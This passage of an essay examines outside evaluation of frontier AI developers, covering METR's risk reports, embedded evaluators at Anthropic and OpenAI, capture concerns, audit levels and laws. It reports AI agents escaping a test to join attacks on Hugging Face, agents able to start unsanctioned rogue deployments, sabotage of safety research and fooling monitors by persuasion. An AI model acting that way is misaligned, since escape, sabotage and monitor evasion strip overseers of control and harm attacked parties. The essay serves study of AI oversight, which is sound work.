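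Caveats do less to counter the credit a company gets for allowing a review at all, such as thezvi's praise of Anthropic. That praise is fair, but it could easily lead an audience to trust the company's risk determinations, which METR had just criticised.

Publishing criticism can also make the more open company look worse than its competitors. Someone who reads that METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's report, but reads nothing about a developer that has published no review, might conclude that Anthropic's models are more dangerous. Other developers could then decide they are better off without a reviewer. METR partly avoided this problem in its *Frontier Risk Report* by assessing four developers over the same four weeks, so no participant was the only one open to criticism.

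## Do embedded evaluators and audit rules answer the objections?

Under most review terms so far, a developer can choose a friendly reviewer, limit what the reviewer sees, allow too little time, control the published text and ignore the result. During 2026, METR and several developers tried arrangements that address some of these objections, and governments began to set expectations for outside evaluation.

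### METR's assessment of four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR assessed a danger itself instead of commenting on a developer's document. It asked whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR examined the agents' means, motive and opportunity: what harmful actions they could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether they could get past the company's safeguards.

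The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and METR ran its own tests. The companies also supplied private information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust enough to survive serious efforts to stop them. It expected the agents to get substantially better at this within months.

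METR chose which danger to assess, so a developer can't steer this kind of assessment by leaving that danger out of its risk report. METR also examined each company's internal use of AI at a fixed time, so it didn't have to wait for a release. But the companies still supplied much of the evidence, and METR could assess only those that agreed to take part.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its private facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

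METR also allowed any company to leave silently at any point before approving the release of its private information. This recreates the problem of the unpublished review, because a company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn without readers knowing it had taken part. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting details were removed without a note.

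METR acknowledged that it accepted these terms because it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this dependence affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but its account is some of the best available evidence that a reviewer can soften its work without taking a fee from anyone.

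In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test onto the open internet, and roughly 700 of them joined attacks on the software company Hugging Face, Semafor reported. METR's warning about small-scale escapes looks well judged, though this was not quite the danger it had described, because the agents started in a test that OpenAI was running. The pilot did not require any company to act on that warning, and METR had written that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

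### METR inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised similar access. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, reports that when the companies negotiated terms, both sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open.

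On 14 October, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposed three questions to study: what a company's internal incidents reveal about its models' alignment, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. It also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on access.

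The next day, Anthropic announced its terms for the six METR employees. They can use internal tools and systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, but they can't see customer data or legally privileged information, and they ordinarily can't see the models' architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

Anthropic has plausible reasons for excluding architecture. The evaluators also work with its competitors, and Anthropic considers this information likely to do damage if it leaks but usually of little relevance to risk. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a detailed Japanese account of the terms, explains that Anthropic can approve exceptions. The worry about leaks is realistic, since METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier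 in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. But Anthropic has the final say on whether a passage belongs in one of those categories. If it stretched a category to remove something embarrassing, readers would depend on METR to tell them.

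METR gets these terms because it is in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier have similar freedom to publish but receive less information. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations, see what Anthropic decides they need, and must get its approval to publish.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. In July 2026 it published a pilot review of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report, one of the few detailed reviews by anyone other than METR. According to 春夏冬, SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of helping someone cause a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons, and a low but quite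 uncertain risk with novel ones. Anthropic could have vetoed the review. SecureBio is now reviewing the equivalent section of the August report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it wider access and publication rights afterwards.

### What deeper access could reveal

METR's review of 20 October gives some idea of what inside access could add. Anthropic's internal version of the report included examples of worrying behaviour and of how the company's monitoring responded to them. After reading these, METR thought two ways for a model to sabotage safety research were more dangerous, and the monitoring weaker, than the public information suggested.

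METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. It also criticised a benchmark Anthropic had used to estimate how well models could evade monitoring, because the benchmark left out tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. METR wanted Anthropic to test its monitoring end to end and publish four of the redacted details.

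An embedded team could check such points itself. It could look up how often the monitoring had missed something, or watch a model during training instead of reading about it afterwards. It also has no 30-day deadline and could raise a problem before executives decide what to do with a model, though they wouldn't have to wait for its opinion.

Six people is a small team for this work. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Anthropic also requires the team to keep its work separate from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. That protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means fewer colleagues can point out the team's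 mistakes.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attacks shows how quickly the material can overwhelm a small team. Three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and found about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is roughly a short word), plus more than 70,000 messages and files. To read just the transcripts on site, each person would have had to finish about 72 a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they wrote in their report had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

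### Accenture and the risk of capture

Capture means that an overseer comes to share the interests or outlook of the organisation it oversees. This can happen without corruption, for example when an evaluator who eats lunch with a company's safety staff every day starts to give them the benefit of the doubt.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture raised a more direct concern about money. On 18 September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm's AI business, Faculty, would evaluate its models, test its safeguards and try to make the models misbehave. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an AFP story in The Straits Times. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Accenture also has an interest in Claude's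 commercial success, because the two companies had already agreed in December 2025 to form a joint business group to help large companies adopt it.

The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. A flat fee from Anthropic could meet the payment condition, but Accenture's wider business with Anthropic seems hard to reconcile with the condition on other business.

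Anthropic defines independence more loosely: evaluators must hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may meet that definition and still have reason to avoid embarrassing a valuable partner. A consulting firm with many clients also has a reputation to protect, but the people who lose a contract usually notice the loss sooner than others notice the benefits of the firm's good name.

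Critics have also questioned METR's independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, as well as donations made by, or at the direction of, their employees. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could afford to stop working with any one developer, though the lost access would be harder to replace than money.

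A rough calculation with invented figures suggests that an embedded evaluator's deeper access is worth the risk of capture wherever the main problem is missing facts. Suppose a reviewer who works from documents detects only 5% of the false factual claims in a company's case, while an embedded evaluator detects 50%. If familiarity leads the embedded evaluator to stay silent about one in five of the errors it finds, it still reports 40% of the false claims. It would have to stay silent about nine in ten to report as few as the document reviewer.

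Capture probably does more harm on questions of judgement, such as whether a risk is "low" or "very low", because an evaluator can favour the company without hiding anything. The public may also trust an embedded evaluator much more than an ordinary reviewer, so each lapse would mislead more people. Having several teams with different funders would help. Anthropic says it eventually wants more than one evaluator in the top tier, each publishing its own analysis.

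### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attacks, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR for that investigation.

OpenAI said the three employees it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

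The three employees gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had disclosed or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three said their dismissals were making former colleagues afraid.

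Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. OpenAI may have had evidence of a serious breach that it can't publish without revealing more secrets. But the dismissals could harm external review either way. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them which records matter and where the company's account is incomplete, and employees who aren't sure what counts as sharing too much have a strong reason to say little.

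Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but that did not happen. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. METR was also one of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November.

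### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI announced those agreements on 16 November. They vary a great deal, as Zvi shows in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, and will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have agreed in principle on a broader study of monitoring, but not on its scope.
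- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Zvi thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo's publication terms are fairly strong. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

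The rule on interviews is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it would also make it hard for Apollo to report an employee's account of a private meeting that left no record. If OpenAI refused to confirm something, Apollo could at least report the refusal.

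None of this amounts to the employee-level access that Altman publicly promised in September. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team and chooses which staff the team can speak to. Zvi says that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's Slack messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, OpenAI was already bargaining with outside auditors over small improvements in access, despite Altman's promise.

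The agreements still let outsiders test claims that OpenAI would otherwise have made alone. Apollo, for example, will check whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether models have tried to do so in internal use. If OpenAI treats these projects as a first step, their short length may not matter much. Transluce and OpenAI already plan a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models.

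### A test that reveals no secrets

Google has taken part in a test designed to let an outside evaluator assess its Gemini model without either side revealing its material to the other. The evaluator, AVERI, is an auditing nonprofit where Miles Brundage, who led the writing of the proposal for frontier AI audits, works. AVERI wanted to keep its questions secret because Google could otherwise have trained Gemini to answer them well, and Google did not want to hand over the model. Both sides therefore approved the testing software in advance, then placed the encrypted questions and the model in a secure area of Google's hardware, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

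This method weakens the usual argument for secrecy, at least for tests with fixed questions. It did not help the public much, because AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and neither published a safety score. It also can't replace interviews or a search through company records.

### How much assurance each arrangement gives

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They recommend the first as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They rated METR's 2025 review themselves, but the other placements in the table are a judgement based on the published terms.

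| Level | What auditors do | Arrangements that seem to fit |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on the company's information and speak mainly about a particular system | METR's reviews of October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026; SecureBio's pilot; METR's review of 20 October, near the bottom; most of OpenAI's November agreements |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company | The *Frontier Risk Report* and METR's November study of Anthropic's pace come close; METR's embedded team could reach it |
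| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine more of its systems and processes | None, and not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | None, and not yet feasible |

The first group relied mostly on evidence the developer had produced. In the 2025 pilot, METR had some separate evidence from its earlier measurements of how long a software task Claude models could complete, but it had not made those measurements specifically for the review.

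The *Frontier Risk Report* comes close to the second level because METR tested internal models itself and looked at how whole companies used them. It falls short because METR accepted much of what the companies said about their monitoring without verifying it. METR's embedded team could check such statements against original records, but the level its review reaches will depend on what it checks. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR has promised that its report will describe its scope, access and limitations, so readers should be able to judge which level it reaches.

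Brundage and colleagues also propose rules for auditors. They want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. An audit's findings would expire automatically once its main assumptions no longer held. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as an American board supervises the firms that audit public companies.

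A higher AAL gives more assurance but does not oblige anyone to act. A developer could obtain a perfect AAL-4 audit, learn that its model was dangerous, and release it anyway, unless a law or contract prohibited it.

### Accords, codes and laws

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It also covers internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, so a company that received a damaging evaluation would have no legal duty to change its plans. OpenAI says its November agreements carry out its commitments under the accord. If that is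 right, a company can satisfy the accord by choosing its own assessors and giving them narrow tasks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is more specific. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders test models that could pose risks on a large scale. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator after searching. The developer appoints the evaluator, and a bad result does not automatically block a release. But the developer must report on its risk assessment to the EU's AI Office, and the European Commission can fine a developer or restrict a model under the AI Act. The code mainly requires outsiders to test models, so a developer could comply without letting anyone review the reasoning behind its final determination.

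Lawmakers in California have considered two other approaches. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could choose whether to seek certification and from which body, and a certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits. A developer that failed would lose that protection but could still release its model. AB 1405 would have made auditors enrol with the state and follow rules on independence, but it would not by itself have required a developer to commission an audit.

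Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, the licensing bill proposed to the United States Congress, because they want independent evaluation to be compulsory. Licensing could exclude reviewers who lack expertise or have obvious conflicts of interest. But Gujarat's pollution auditors also needed certification, and it did not keep them honest. Licensing is therefore unlikely to prevent lenient reviews if developers can still choose among licensed reviewers.

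Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The main difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and the regulator that sends them can order it to change. Amodei's late-November proposal to let regulators block a release is closer to bank supervision than anything METR's team can do under its contract.

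| Objection | *Frontier Risk Report* | METR inside Anthropic | OpenAI's November agreements | White House accord | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses the reviewer | Not removed, since companies could decline or leave | Not removed | Not removed, and OpenAI often approves team members | Not removed | Not removed, though evaluators must be qualified | Partly removed by licensing |
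| The reviewer sees too little | Partly removed | Mostly removed, with a few stated exclusions | Partly removed, within narrow projects | Depends on each company's agreements | Partly removed for model tests | Depends on the powers that licensed reviewers receive |
| The reviewer has too little time | Partly removed, since no release date set the schedule | Mostly removed, though the team is small | Partly removed, with projects from six weeks to four months | Not addressed | Partly removed for model tests | Depends on the final rules |
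| The developer controls publication | Partly removed, with no approval right but a silent exit | Mostly removed, though Anthropic decides what fits the redaction categories | Varies, with stronger terms for Apollo than for Transluce | Depends on each company's agreements | Partly removed, since a regulator receives the developer's report | Depends on the final rules |
| Nothing follows a bad finding | Not removed | Not removed | Not removed | Not removed | Partly removed, since a regulator can act | Depends on the penalties in the final law |
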